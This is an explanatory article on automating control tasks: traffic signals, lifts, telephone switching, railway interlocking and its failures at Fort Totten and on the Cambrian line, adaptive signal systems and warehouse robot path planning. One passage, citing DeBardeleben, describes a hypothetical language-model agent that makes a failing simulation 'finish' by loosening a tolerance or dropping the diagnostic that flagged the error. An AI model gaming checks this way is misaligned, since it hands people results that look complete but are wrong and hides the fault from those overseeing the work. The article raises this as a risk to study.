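# Handing control tasks to AI systems: traffic, logistics and the question of reliability

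## What it means to hand a control task to a machine

In automatic control, a device measures a process and issues commands to it, so that no person has to make each decision. A thermostat does this for a boiler, and a traffic signal does it for a road junction. For most of the twentieth century, engineers wrote out in advance every response such a device could make. Many now build devices that search for a plan or learn their behaviour through training. Road authorities, warehouse companies and aviation agencies have begun giving these systems work that people used to do, or that nobody could do at that scale.

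A controller is the person or system that reads the state of a process and issues commands to change it. The controller repeatedly measures, decides and acts, in a cycle engineers call the control loop.

### One junction, three controllers

Where a main road meets a quiet side road, a traffic signal controller measures how many cars are waiting on each approach and for how long. Every second or so, it decides whether to keep the current green light or change it, and sends the command to the lamps. Cars then move or stay put, and the controller measures the new queues.

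Some arithmetic shows why that last step matters. The queue on the side road changes like this:

queue at the end = queue at the start + arrivals − departures

A traffic signal can influence only departures from the queue. Suppose a car arrives every ten seconds and the red lasts a minute, so six cars are waiting when the light turns green. One car then leaves every two seconds while new ones join at the back, so the queue shrinks by 0.4 cars a second and clears in 15 seconds. If the arrival rate doubles, twelve cars are waiting, the queue shrinks by only 0.3 cars a second, and clearing it takes 40 seconds. A controller that still gives 15 seconds of green leaves seven or eight cars behind, and more on the next cycle.

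A police officer standing in the crossing handled this by eye and with hand signals, holding main-road traffic a little longer when the side road had filled up. The officer also waved ambulances through, noticed when a lorry had stalled, and spoke to drivers who ignored the signals, none of which appears in the queue equation.

The timer that replaced the officer measured only time. A person still decided how many seconds each road should get, but did so in an office weeks in advance. An engineer counted traffic on some ordinary days, worked out the timings, and set the dial.

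A detector-driven controller restores some of the measuring. Typically, a coil of wire under the road surface registers metal above it, and the controller extends the green while cars keep coming. This handles the doubled arrivals well enough, but not the stalled lorry, which produces the same signal in the coil as a waiting one. The ambulance needs separate equipment, and a person still has to deal with the lorry.

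### Lift operators and telephone operators

Lifts went through the same change more slowly, and there are better records of who did what. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series for the trade magazine Elevator World, the architectural historian Lee Gray traces the first lifts without operators to the 1890s, when they served private houses and small apartment buildings. The car travelled to its floor by itself but answered only one call at a time. Gray counts eight steps that the passenger had to carry out, four of which were opening or closing doors.

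In big buildings, elevator operators stayed on while engineers automated their tasks one by one. Otis Elevator Company engineers David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson described the order in a 1925 patent application quoted in Elevator World. Operators had once controlled starting, stopping, direction and how quickly the car sped up and slowed down. Machinery first took over the rate of acceleration, then the levelling of the car with the landing, then the choice of how far from the landing to start slowing.

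In the team's first design of that year, the operator pressed floor buttons for the passengers, worked the doors and started the car. The car stopped by itself for anyone waiting to go its way. To track its position, the engineers attached two steel tapes to the car, one winding up as the other unwound. The tapes drove a selector with a switch for each floor. Yet the operator still had an emergency stop, a switch for passing floors when the car was full and a handwheel for reversing direction. Gray reads the crowded panel as reluctance to remove the operator altogether. A second design, filed that May, needed no operator and used a weight sensor under the floor to register that someone had boarded. In a third, for department stores, the car stopped at every floor by itself, so the operator had time to announce the merchandise.

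Building owners wanted to save the wages they paid lift operators. In a 1927 paper cited by Gray, an Otis representative told building managers that running two lifts day and night took four operators, whose wages totalled about $4,000 a year. Some owners compromised by installing a switch that let an operator run the lift during rush hours and passengers use the buttons the rest of the time.

The Otis engineer Stephen Nichols (2018), in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, in Dallas, about sixty years later than Gray does. They probably differ over whether a lift needs automatic doors to count as operatorless, since Nichols dates such doors to 1948 and Gray's early passengers had to work the doors themselves.

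Elevator operators controlled the car, but they also provided company, which the buttons that replaced them did not. In a 1953 newspaper clipping in the Pessimists Archive, the president of a union local told tenants that operators protected them against assault and robbery. He had members to defend, but a 1963 news item, apparently reposted by Realtime1960s, also describes women who would not board an empty automatic car. It says newer buildings had installed television cameras, although no police figures showed a rise in crime.

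Machines rarely seem to replace an entire occupation in this way. According to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, James Bessen of Boston University examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, the lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

Telephone switching took decades to hand over to machines, although it looks like an easier case because the task is only to connect one line to another. Inventors had a mechanical switch by 1889, but AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978.

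In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) examine why automating switching took so long. They point to the many other activities in the company that depended on the operators, who at one time made up more than half its workforce. Changing the switch meant changing much of the business around it. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or the service areas grew. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that even a narrowly defined task can be hard to automate when it interacts with many others.

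According to the Richmond Fed, Bell's managers waited because they valued the flexibility and intelligence of human operators, and because they saw that an automatic exchange left customers to do the work of dialing. Lift passengers were in much the same position with their doors. Operators handled long-distance calls for longer, because relaying each one could take several skilled people. Time reported it as news when a Bell Laboratories machine in Philadelphia began connecting these calls unaided.

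Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that AT&T mechanised more than half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940, and that later cohorts of young women found clerical and service jobs instead of operator work. But women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of the labour force a decade later.

### Degrees of automation

The word "automatic" is too coarse to describe the Otis lift of early 1925, because the car stopped itself but the operator shut the doors. Engineers needed more precise terms, and the ones they still use came from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. In the version engineers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at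 level 2, narrows them at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first and reports afterwards, with less reporting at each level, until at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

A single number hides a good deal, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the task itself into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and allowed each part its own level. The junction comes out like this:

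| Who runs the junction | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Timer | None | Engineer, in advance | Engineer, in advance | Machine |
| Detector-driven controller | Machine, vehicle presence only | Machine | Machine, by written rule | Machine |
| Control room with computer advice | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person accepts | Machine |

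The bottom row is an advisory system, which recommends an action that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Advisory systems go no higher than level 5 on the ten-point scale. Closed-loop control, in which the machine's decision takes effect without a person approving it, starts at level 6. (Control engineers also use "closed-loop" for any control that feeds results back into the next decision, whoever makes it.) The US Federal Aviation Administration's SMART system, which recommends changes to flight schedules, is advisory, while the system that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee is closed-loop.

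Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, but if the person watching doesn't respond, a level 6 system carries out its proposal and a level 5 system does not. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat this as the crucial distinction in overseeing AI in critical infrastructure. They call the arrangement that requires approval "human in the loop" and the one that permits an override "human on the loop". They think approval suits decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure. It can't work where the process is too fast for people, as when an electricity grid has to balance its load within milliseconds, and there they accept full automation within preset limits. They also expect one installation to use several modes at once, or to switch between them.

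Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. When traffic control moves up the scale, for example, an officer who becomes a control-room supervisor watches screens for most of a shift, which takes a different skill from directing cars.

### Reliable, safe, available

Before anyone moves a task up that scale they will want to know whether the machine is good enough, and "good enough" covers at least three properties that people often run together. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it was specified to do for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Availability is the share of time in which the system is able to do its job:

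availability = average time working ÷ (average time working + average time to repair)

A traffic signal that develops a fault and stays red on all approaches is safe but useless. It has failed its specification, which counts against its reliability, and its availability falls with every hour until a technician arrives. The safety is also temporary, because drivers who have waited twenty minutes start to creep through.

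Engineers nevertheless choose this failure. In a fail-safe design, a detected fault leads to a state that does no harm. Elisha Otis's lift brake of 1852 is an early example. As Nichols describes it, when the hoisting rope failed, a spring drove shoes into notches in the guide rails and the car stopped. Passengers might be stuck between floors, but they survived. The method requires a harmless state within reach, which exists for a lift or a junction but not for an aircraft in flight.

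One system can also be more available than another but less reliable. For example, one signal might break down about once a year and take four hours to repair, while another goes dark once a day for ten seconds and restarts. The second signal has the higher availability, 99.99 per cent against 99.95. But if faults occur at random, the chance of a week without one is e to the power of minus the expected number of faults, which is about 98 per cent for the first signal and less than one in a thousand for the second. Which signal is preferable depends on what could happen at that junction during ten seconds without a signal.

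Worse for anyone relying on test results, a perfectly reliable system can be unsafe. Suppose the engineer gives pedestrians ten seconds to cross twelve metres of road, which assumes a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs fifteen. The signal can work as specified for twenty years and still leave that person in the road every time. Counting breakdowns won't reveal the fault because it is in the specification.

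### Kinds of controller

The way to find such a fault depends on how the controller works. In a fixed-rule controller, engineers have written down every response in advance. For example, one rule might change the lights if a car has waited on the side road for twenty seconds and there is a gap in traffic on the main road. A colleague can read that rule and object to it.

A planning controller uses a model of the process, such as the queue equation above, and a stated measure of success, such as total waiting time. Every few seconds it predicts the results of various sequences of green lights, commands the first step of the best one, and plans again from the new measurements. Nobody has written the individual responses, but people can still inspect the model and the measure, which limit how good the plan can be.

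A learned controller may have no rule that a person can read. Its developers run it on data or in a simulated junction, score the results, and let a training procedure adjust thousands or millions of numbers until the scores improve. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Testing shows how the policy behaves in the situations the testers tried.

Language models are also products of training, but mostly on text rather than on the task at hand. A model given a written description of a junction and access to the right software can produce a command for the lights, though nobody built it for traffic. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) argues that such models are already moving from advice into operational control. His example comes from his own field, scientific computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory.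 An organisation asks a language-model agent to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent runs a full control loop: it reads the logs, changes the settings, resubmits the job and reads the logs again. It might get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that had flagged the trouble. The run would then complete as requested but still contain the physical error.

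## Controllers that follow fixed rules: traffic signals and railway signalling

Fixed-rule controllers run most of the world's traffic signals and railway signalling. For some railways, engineers have proved mathematically that the software follows its rules. Railway signalling still failed dangerously in Washington in 2009 and in Wales in 2017, and official investigators traced both failures in detail.

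### How detectors extend a green light

Traffic engineers begin by listing the movements at a junction, such as cars turning left from the main road or pedestrians crossing the side road. Two movements conflict if their paths cross. A phase gives a green light to one movement, or to several that don't conflict, and the controller works through the phases in order.

North American controllers keep conflicting phases apart with "rings" and "barriers". Where people drive on the right, a left turn cuts across oncoming traffic, so the phases for the left turn and the oncoming traffic belong to the same ring and run one after the other. A second ring runs at the same time, so cars going straight ahead can move alongside those turning left from the same direction. A barrier separates the main road's phases from the side road's, and both rings must cross it together. According to National Academies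 Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, this prevents the controller from timing conflicting movements in different rings at once.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) advises engineers to keep the number of signal phases down because each one takes time from the others. If each change of phase uses five seconds of yellow and red, a 60-second cycle loses ten seconds with two phases and twenty with four.

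FHWA lists five basic settings for a phase: minimum green, extension, maximum green, yellow and red. Suppose the side road from the earlier example has a minimum green of 8 seconds, an extension of 3 and a maximum of 30. When a car stops over the detector, the controller registers a "call", or request for service. When the side road's turn comes, the green lasts at least 8 seconds whatever the detector registers. According to a University of Idaho course, the minimum has to give the queue time to start moving, but a long minimum wastes green time when only a car or two is waiting.

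Each car that crosses the detector restarts the 3-second extension timer. If the timer runs out before another car arrives, the controller ends the green, which engineers call a gap-out. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, the queue takes 15 seconds to clear. After that a car comes only every ten seconds, so the green ends at about 18 seconds.

On the busier day the queue needs 40 seconds to clear and no gap appears. A car has been waiting on the main road since the side road turned green, and its call started the maximum-green timer. Whoever configured the controller set that maximum to 30 seconds, so at 30 seconds the controller ends the green (a max-out) with three cars still in the queue.

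The rules depend on a working detector, though. If the wire loop breaks and registers nothing, the controller receives no call from the side road, and drivers there sit at red. Engineers can guard against this with a setting called minimum recall, which FHWA defines as serving a phase for at least its minimum green whether or not a vehicle is there.

### The conflict monitor

These timing rules don't help if the equipment carrying them out breaks. The controller may select the right phase while a faulty switch leaves another green light on. A patent for one monitoring device, *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, lists other causes of improper signals, including a malfunctioning controller, bad wiring in the cabinet and the wrong supply voltage.

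Besides the controller, the roadside cabinet holds a second device, the conflict monitor. Washington State's transport department has a test method for the monitor supplied with each controller cabinet. The monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and compares it with a fixed list of the greens that may appear together. It takes no part in timing the lights. If a forbidden pair lights up for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing. The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red on every approach in this case. The lights keep flashing until a technician arrives, as Jefferson County in Colorado explains to residents in *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021).

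Eight phases form only 28 pairs, so a technician can check them all by hand. The monitor also works the same way however complicated the controller becomes, which is why engineers now put similar safety guards around learned controllers.

However, it cannot detect a misaligned signal head. Jefferson County adds that crashes and strong winds sometimes twist a signal head until drivers on the wrong road can see it. Drivers on both roads may then see a green light even though every voltage in the cabinet is correct.

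### Railway interlocking

Railways need stricter rules than roads because a fast train often can't stop within the distance its driver can see. A traffic signal turns green whether or not the crossing is empty, so drivers have to check for themselves. A railway signal may let a train proceed only after the equipment has confirmed that the track ahead is safe to enter.

The part that decides this is the interlocking. It takes a request for a route and, as RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes it, assesses whether the route is compatible with the infrastructure and with other routes. (RAIB is the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.) In simplified form, the rule is:

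signal clears = no conflicting route is set AND all points are in position and locked AND every track section on the route is empty

Many railways use track circuits to detect whether a section of track is empty. Equipment at one end feeds a current into the rails, and a receiver at the other end uses it to hold up a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains unnecessarily but don't let one run into another.

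After the checks, the interlocking locks the route and then clears the signal. The signaller can no longer move the points under the train or set a route across its path. If the signaller cancels the route while a train is approaching, the signal goes to red but the points stay locked until the train has had time to stop. As the train moves, the interlocking releases the sections behind it for other routes.

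The conditions must also stay true. If a section unexpectedly shows as occupied, or a set of points loses its lock, the signal returns to red. The US National Transportation Safety Board states in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that equipment must verify all necessary conditions before it permits a movement and keep verifying them for as long as it permits the movement.

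### Trains without drivers

Automatic metros apply the same logic but send speed commands to the train, so no one has to read a coloured light. Washington's Metrorail divided the work among three subsystems. Train protection detected trains and set the highest safe speed, train operation worked the motors and brakes, and train supervision handled routes and the timetable. Control-room staff could slow a train to suit the timetable, but they couldn't alter the speed commands from the protection system. If a train received no speed command, its permitted speed defaulted to zero.

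Metrorail kept an operator in the cab. On a driverless line, nobody watches the track ahead or checks for a coat caught in a door, so engineers have to turn those checks into further conditions. For instance, the train may leave only if its doors are shut and locked, and the doors may open only if the train has stopped in the right place at a platform. Each condition needs a sensor to detect whether it is met and a rule that uses the sensor's reading.

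Paris Metro Line 14, which opened in 1998, runs without drivers. Its builders wrote the safety-critical software using the B-method, a way of developing a program together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

### What a proof establishes

In the B-method, engineers first describe the system as a set of variables and write down a statement about them that must always be true, called an invariant. For a railway, one invariant might be that no track section belongs to two trains at once. If A is the set of sections reserved for one train and B the set reserved for another, then:

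A ∩ B = ∅

Engineers next describe each operation that changes the variables. Suppose one operation adds a section s to the first train's set, and may run only if s is not in B. They have to prove that if the invariant held before the operation, it holds afterwards. Here the proof takes one line:

(A ∪ {s}) ∩ B = (A ∩ B) ∪ ({s} ∩ B) = ∅ ∪ ∅ = ∅

If the system starts with no sections reserved and every operation passes this test, no sequence of operations can give a section to two trains. The engineers then rewrite the description step by step, making it more detailed and closer to a program, and prove that each version agrees with the one before it. The last version is simple enough for software to translate into ordinary code.

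Testing can't match this coverage. A short line with 20 sections and five trains, where each section is either free or reserved for one of the trains, has 6 to the power of 20 possible arrangements, or about 3.7 million billion. A computer checking a million a second would need 116 years to check them all. RAIB gives the same reason for European railway standards not relying on testing alone for complex safety-critical software.

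*Météor* (1999), by Behm, Benoit, Faivre and colleagues, describes the Line 14 software, which they developed. They wrote 115,000 lines in the B language, which became 86,000 lines of code in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. Showing that the software met its specification took 27,800 proofs. Proof software completed more than nine in ten of them automatically, and people guided the rest. The team reported that later testing found no errors in the proved software. This is the builders' own account, but the result is striking for a program of this size.

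The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. For example, engineers could prove that two trains never share a section but forget to require an empty section beyond a stopping point in case a train overruns it. The proof also cannot confirm that the sensor reports are correct. The program may record section 12 as empty when a train is on it, and the proof would still hold. The proof applies to the machine on the train only if the translation software, the compiler and the processor also work correctly.

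### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009 a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency crews took 52 people to hospital.

The stationary train was on a 738-foot track circuit that registered as empty. NTSB investigators found that an amplifier in the circuit's transmitter was producing stray electrical pulses. The pulses reached the receiver through the equipment rack rather than the rails, and they resembled the proper signal closely enough to keep the relay energized even though the train's wheels were diverting the real signal as they should.

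The circuit had been failing for five days. On 17 June a crew had replaced the part that fed the signal into the rails, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to get the circuit working. After that, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. An undetected train stopped receiving speed commands, so its permitted speed fell to zero and it began to slow down. But it usually coasted into the next section, where a working circuit detected it and the commands resumed. Operators didn't report this because brief losses of speed commands were common.

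Train 214 was moving more slowly than the others because another train was just ahead and Train 214's operator was driving by hand, below the speed the system allowed. When the commands disappeared, the fail-safe default of zero speed stopped the train with its whole length inside the faulty section, where the system couldn't detect it.

The train behind was running automatically. Its speed command dropped to zero for 39 seconds, then returned to 55 mph because the track ahead appeared to be clear. The collision cut the power 48 seconds later. The operator had pressed the emergency brake, but there wasn't enough distance left to stop by the time the stationary train came fully into view.

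Metrorail's designers had assumed that a broken track circuit would show a train that wasn't there rather than miss one that was there. Power cuts and broken wires do have that effect, but a stray signal that imitates the real one can make the circuit miss a train. A 1980 safety analysis of the system hadn't considered faults in the track circuits. The rule that set the speed worked correctly on the information it received, so a proof of that rule would have been valid despite the crash.

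The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, had already had a warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in one evening. The operators of the trains behind saw them and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short by their own estimates. WMATA's engineers suspected an electrical short between two cables and replaced every component of the circuit. Tests arranged by the NTSB in 2009 found the same kind of stray pulses in the old Rosslyn modules as in the ones at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

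After Rosslyn, WMATA told technicians to test circuits by connecting the rails in the middle of a section as well as at the transmitter end, because a circuit could pass at the end and still miss a train in the middle. It also wrote software to search past records for circuits that lost trains. The program looked for any section that showed as empty less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, which is too soon for even a four-car train to have left. But none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew the new test procedure, and WMATA had no record of anyone running the software every month, as its engineers had recommended.

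The NTSB concluded that the proper test would have exposed the Fort Totten fault on 17 June or the day after. The leader of the crew that replaced the part said her team had tested the circuit at three points and it had passed each time. The stored data were too erratic to confirm this, and after the accident the circuit failed when tested in the middle. Control-room staff also had little chance of catching the fault, because their system produced about 3,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed not to have detected a train and automatically cleared any that nobody had acknowledged within a minute.

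The NTSB rejected the explanation that WMATA had caused the fault by fitting another manufacturer's part to the original equipment, because it found the same pulses in circuits made entirely of the original parts. Alstom, the original manufacturer's successor, had advised customers against mixing parts without a thorough engineering analysis.

After the accident, WMATA developed a test for the stray pulses and ran it on 1,482 circuits. It found pulses crossing between units in 82 of them but judged only eight to need correction because of the pulses' strength. WMATA also began running its record-searching software twice a day and had operators drive all trains by hand, with the speed protection still on. Operators now controlled the brakes, but the speed commands still depended on the track circuits. The software could identify a faulty circuit only after the circuit had failed to detect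 a train, so the NTSB urged WMATA to check the data in real time and raise an alert before a collision.

### The Cambrian line, 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. The radio block centre, a computer in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. Both appear on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces the speed.

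In October 2017 the Cambrian Coast line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the approaches to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Someone at a crossing who can see 100 metres along the track has 12 seconds before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but only four and a half seconds if the train is travelling at 80 km/h.

Late on 19 October the radio block centre restarted because a train had requested a piece of track that it had already released and that the system had since given to another train. The software was designed to restart after conflicts of this sort, on the view that restarting was safer than carrying on. Restarts from all causes happened ten to twelve times a year. Each one erased the temporary restrictions from the computer's memory, so a separate server was supposed to send them again.

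This time the server sent nothing. RAIB concluded that one part of the server's program, the Operation thread, had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. Staff had deleted the database and let the logs be overwritten while restoring the service, so investigators couldn't confirm the cause.

The designers had expected that an upload might fail. The server had a lower safety integrity level (a grade for how dependable a safety function must be) than the computer it supplied, so they added a human check. After each restart, the signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before releasing the trains. They did this on 19 October, and the screen showed every restriction in place.

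The same Operation thread supplied data to the screen. When it stopped, the screen kept the information from before the restart, and the button for releasing the trains became available as usual. The server had alarms for broken data links, but the links were working. An error message probably appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. The first three drivers reported nothing. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h while approaching a level crossing, then reported that the information on the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt.

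The signallers' check was wrongly assumed to be independent of the upload. The system needed that independence to reach the required level of safety, but RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified it. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the program from them. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that the screen needed its own source of data.

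The project had a written safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the data in the radio block centre. A formal proof of that requirement might have exposed the fault, but only if the engineers' model allowed for a thread that stops while everything around it keeps running. The test that the project used instead didn't cover such a failure.

An almost identical system in France avoided the problem by accident. The safety case for the Cambrian server relied heavily on work for a high-speed line east of Paris that was still in development. Signallers on that line had no terminal for checking restrictions, and calling on maintenance staff elsewhere after every restart would have been awkward, so the designers moved the restrictions to memory that survives a restart. They could have done the same in Wales, but the supplier thought it unnecessary because the signallers there were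 checking the screen.

Straight after the incident, staff at Machynlleth began entering every restriction by hand after a restart and sending a test train to verify them. Later they switched to forcing a second restart and checking the upload against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. In March 2019 a software update removed the cause of that type of restart.

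These checks all still relied on people following a procedure, so RAIB also asked the supplier for a technical solution that would make the checks unnecessary. In a letter, Oliver Stewart of the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, listed that recommendation as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the restart.

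## Controllers that predict and plan: signals, warehouse robots and airspace

A fixed-rule signal ends the green when a gap appears, even if twenty more cars are about to arrive. A planning controller accounts for those cars because it predicts demand over the coming seconds or hours and compares several plans before it acts. Traffic engineers did much the same on paper before roadside computers did.

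### Webster's formula

In 1958 F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published a formula for the signal cycle that keeps average delay lowest:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds. L is the lost time, in seconds per cycle, when no cars get through because drivers are starting up or the junction is clearing. Y is the junction's load. To find it, an engineer takes the busiest approach in each phase, divides the rate at which cars arrive by the rate at which they can leave on green, and adds up the results.

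On the side road from the earlier example, a car arrives every ten seconds and one can leave every two seconds, so its figure is 0.2. If the main road's figure is 0.5, Y is 0.7. With ten seconds of lost time, the best cycle is 67 seconds. Webster divided the remaining 57 seconds of green in proportion to demand, so the main road gets about 41 seconds and the side road 16. If arrivals on the side road double, Y rises to 0.9 and the best cycle increases to 200 seconds.

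The jump comes from the lost time. Traffic needs Y × C seconds of green in each cycle, but only C − L seconds are available, so C must be at least L / (1 − Y) or the queues will grow. That minimum is 33 seconds at a load of 0.7 and 100 seconds at 0.9. Webster's cycle is twice the minimum in both cases because cars arrive irregularly, and without spare green time the queue from a busy minute would never clear. A much longer cycle would keep drivers waiting at red needlessly.

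Errors in the traffic count therefore matter most when the junction is nearly full. The 67-second cycle can handle a load of up to 0.85, so demand can exceed the engineer's count by 21 per cent before queues grow. The 200-second cycle can handle 0.95, a margin of less than 6 per cent. Engineers often cap the cycle at around two minutes to avoid long red lights, and at a load of 0.9 that cuts the margin to about 2 per cent. At a load of 1 the formula gives no cycle length, since no cycle is long enough.

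### Signals that make their own plans

Webster's engineer made one forecast and used it for months. A signal with detectors further up the road can make a new one every few seconds. Suppose three cars are waiting on the side road and ten are approaching on the main road, which has the green. Changing the lights takes five seconds, and cars leave two seconds apart. The controller compares two plans, serving the side road now or letting the ten cars through first:

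| When the ten cars will arrive | Total delay if the side road goes first | Total delay if the main road goes first |
|---|---|---|
| In 4 seconds | 141 car-seconds | 93 car-seconds |
| In 12 seconds | 61 car-seconds | 117 car-seconds |

The controller should hold the green if the cars are four seconds away. If they are twelve seconds away, it has time to let through most of the cars waiting on the side road first. A controller that predicts twelve seconds when the cars are actually four seconds away will choose the wrong plan and add 48 car-seconds of delay.

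SCOOT, which Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory developed with signal manufacturers in the 1970s, makes this kind of comparison across a network. Its detectors usually sit well back from the stop line, often just after the previous junction, so the computer can predict the queue before the cars join it. Shortly before each change of lights, it compares changing them about four seconds early, on time or about four seconds late. Once a cycle it makes a similar comparison for the offset, the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. Every few minutes it also adjusts the cycle length, aiming to keep the busiest junction at around 90 per cent of capacity. The small steps limit the damage from one bad forecast, but they also make SCOOT slow to respond to sudden surges in traffic, such as when a stadium empties.

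In the laboratory's early trials, mainly in Glasgow and Coventry, SCOOT cut delay by about 12 per cent on average compared with fixed plans that engineers had recently updated. The laboratory had helped to build SCOOT, but it chose a demanding comparison. British researchers later estimated that fixed plans lose about 3 per cent of their benefit each year as traffic changes. A city that replaces a ten-year-old plan with SCOOT should therefore see a larger improvement, but it could have achieved part of that by updating the fixed plan with new traffic counts.

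Sydney's system, SCATS, dates from the same decade and predicts less. Detectors at the stop line measure how much of the last green the traffic used. The computer uses this to adjust the cycle length and pick from stored sets of green times and offsets, while each junction can still end a green early if no one is using it. SCATS is close to a fixed-rule controller because engineers prepare the options in advance. In a trial at Parramatta in western Sydney around 1980, journey times were about the same as under a carefully optimised fixed plan, but drivers stopped less often.

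Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, plans in more detail. A controller that decides every second whether to keep or change the lights has about a billion billion possible sequences for the next minute. Surtrac reduces the number of options by grouping cars that travel close together and treating each group as one job for the junction to schedule. Groups on the same approach must stay in order, so five groups on each of two approaches can go through in only 252 orders. The software searches for the order with the least total delay, begins to follow it, and repeats the search every few seconds. Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the cars it is about to release, so the network needs no central computer.

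The Carnegie Mellon team tested Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in 2012. They drove set routes before and after switching it on, and reported that travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40 per cent. These results are much better than SCOOT's, but a city can't use the two trials to choose between the systems, because Surtrac was compared with the timings Pittsburgh already had and its developers did the measuring.

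### Green Light

These systems need working detectors, which many cities lack. Google Research offers Green Light as an alternative to installing costly hardware or counting cars by hand. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model the traffic at a junction and recommend better timings, including offsets that let cars catch several green lights in a row. City engineers decide whether to adopt a recommendation, and Google (2025) says they can put one in place in as little as five minutes. Between changes the junction keeps running its existing plan, so Green Light can help update an outdated plan but does not respond to accidents as they happen.

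About 20 cities were taking part in Google's Green Light program by July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Boston had used it at 114 junctions by May 2025, while Quebec City, the first Canadian city to join, had used it at 13.

Google claims up to 30 per cent fewer stops and up to 10 per cent lower emissions. Both figures are its own, and they are older than the recent coverage suggests. According to a footnote in Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the company estimated the reduction in stops from early data, comparing traffic before and after timing changes in tests in 2022 and 2023. "Up to" describes the best result, so a typical junction may have gained much less. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of school holidays or roadworks, unless analysts compare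 the junction with similar ones that kept their old timings.

### Two robots in one aisle

A junction controller decides who goes first, but drivers choose their own routes. In an automated warehouse, software has to choose the routes too.

Suppose two robots enter an aisle ten cells long and one robot wide, A from the left and B from the right, each on the shortest route to its destination. Both follow the sensible safety rule of waiting when the next cell is occupied. They meet in the middle and wait for each other indefinitely, which engineers call a deadlock. They haven't collided, but neither will deliver anything until something makes one of them back out.

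A planner with access to both routes can prevent this. It might hold B outside the aisle for ten steps while A comes through, or send B down the next aisle, which adds four steps. The detour is better unless other robots are using that aisle, and then the planner has to account for their routes as well. It must choose a path for every robot so that no two occupy the same cell at the same moment or swap places. Computer scientists call this multi-robot path planning, or multi-agent pathfinding.

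The difficulty grows very quickly with the size of the fleet. On a floor of 100 cells, one robot has 100 possible positions, two robots have 9,900 possible arrangements, and ten have about 60 billion billion. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have nearly ten million combined moves at every step. Finding the plan with the least total travel time is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case without the work growing explosively as the fleet grows.

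Finding a workable plan is easier. In prioritised planning, the software plans the first robot's route, then plans the second robot's route around it, and so on. This is fast, but a poor planning order can leave a robot stuck. For example, if robot A's destination is halfway along the only aisle and its route is planned first, it may park there and block robot B, whereas both would arrive if B's route were planned first.

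Conflict-based search starts with each robot's shortest route and looks for a collision. When it finds one, it makes two versions of the plan, each keeping one of the two robots out of the cell at that moment. If a version contains another collision, it is split the same way. Given enough time, the basic method finds the best plan, but twenty collisions can produce about a million versions, and the plan has to be ready before the robots reach the aisle.

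Real robots are harder to plan for because they take time to turn and speed up. In *DEEPFLEET* (2025), Amazon Robotics reports that established methods often do well with simplified robots but struggle with realistic ones. Researchers have recently been combining search with a model trained to pick out promising moves, so that the search spends its time on those.

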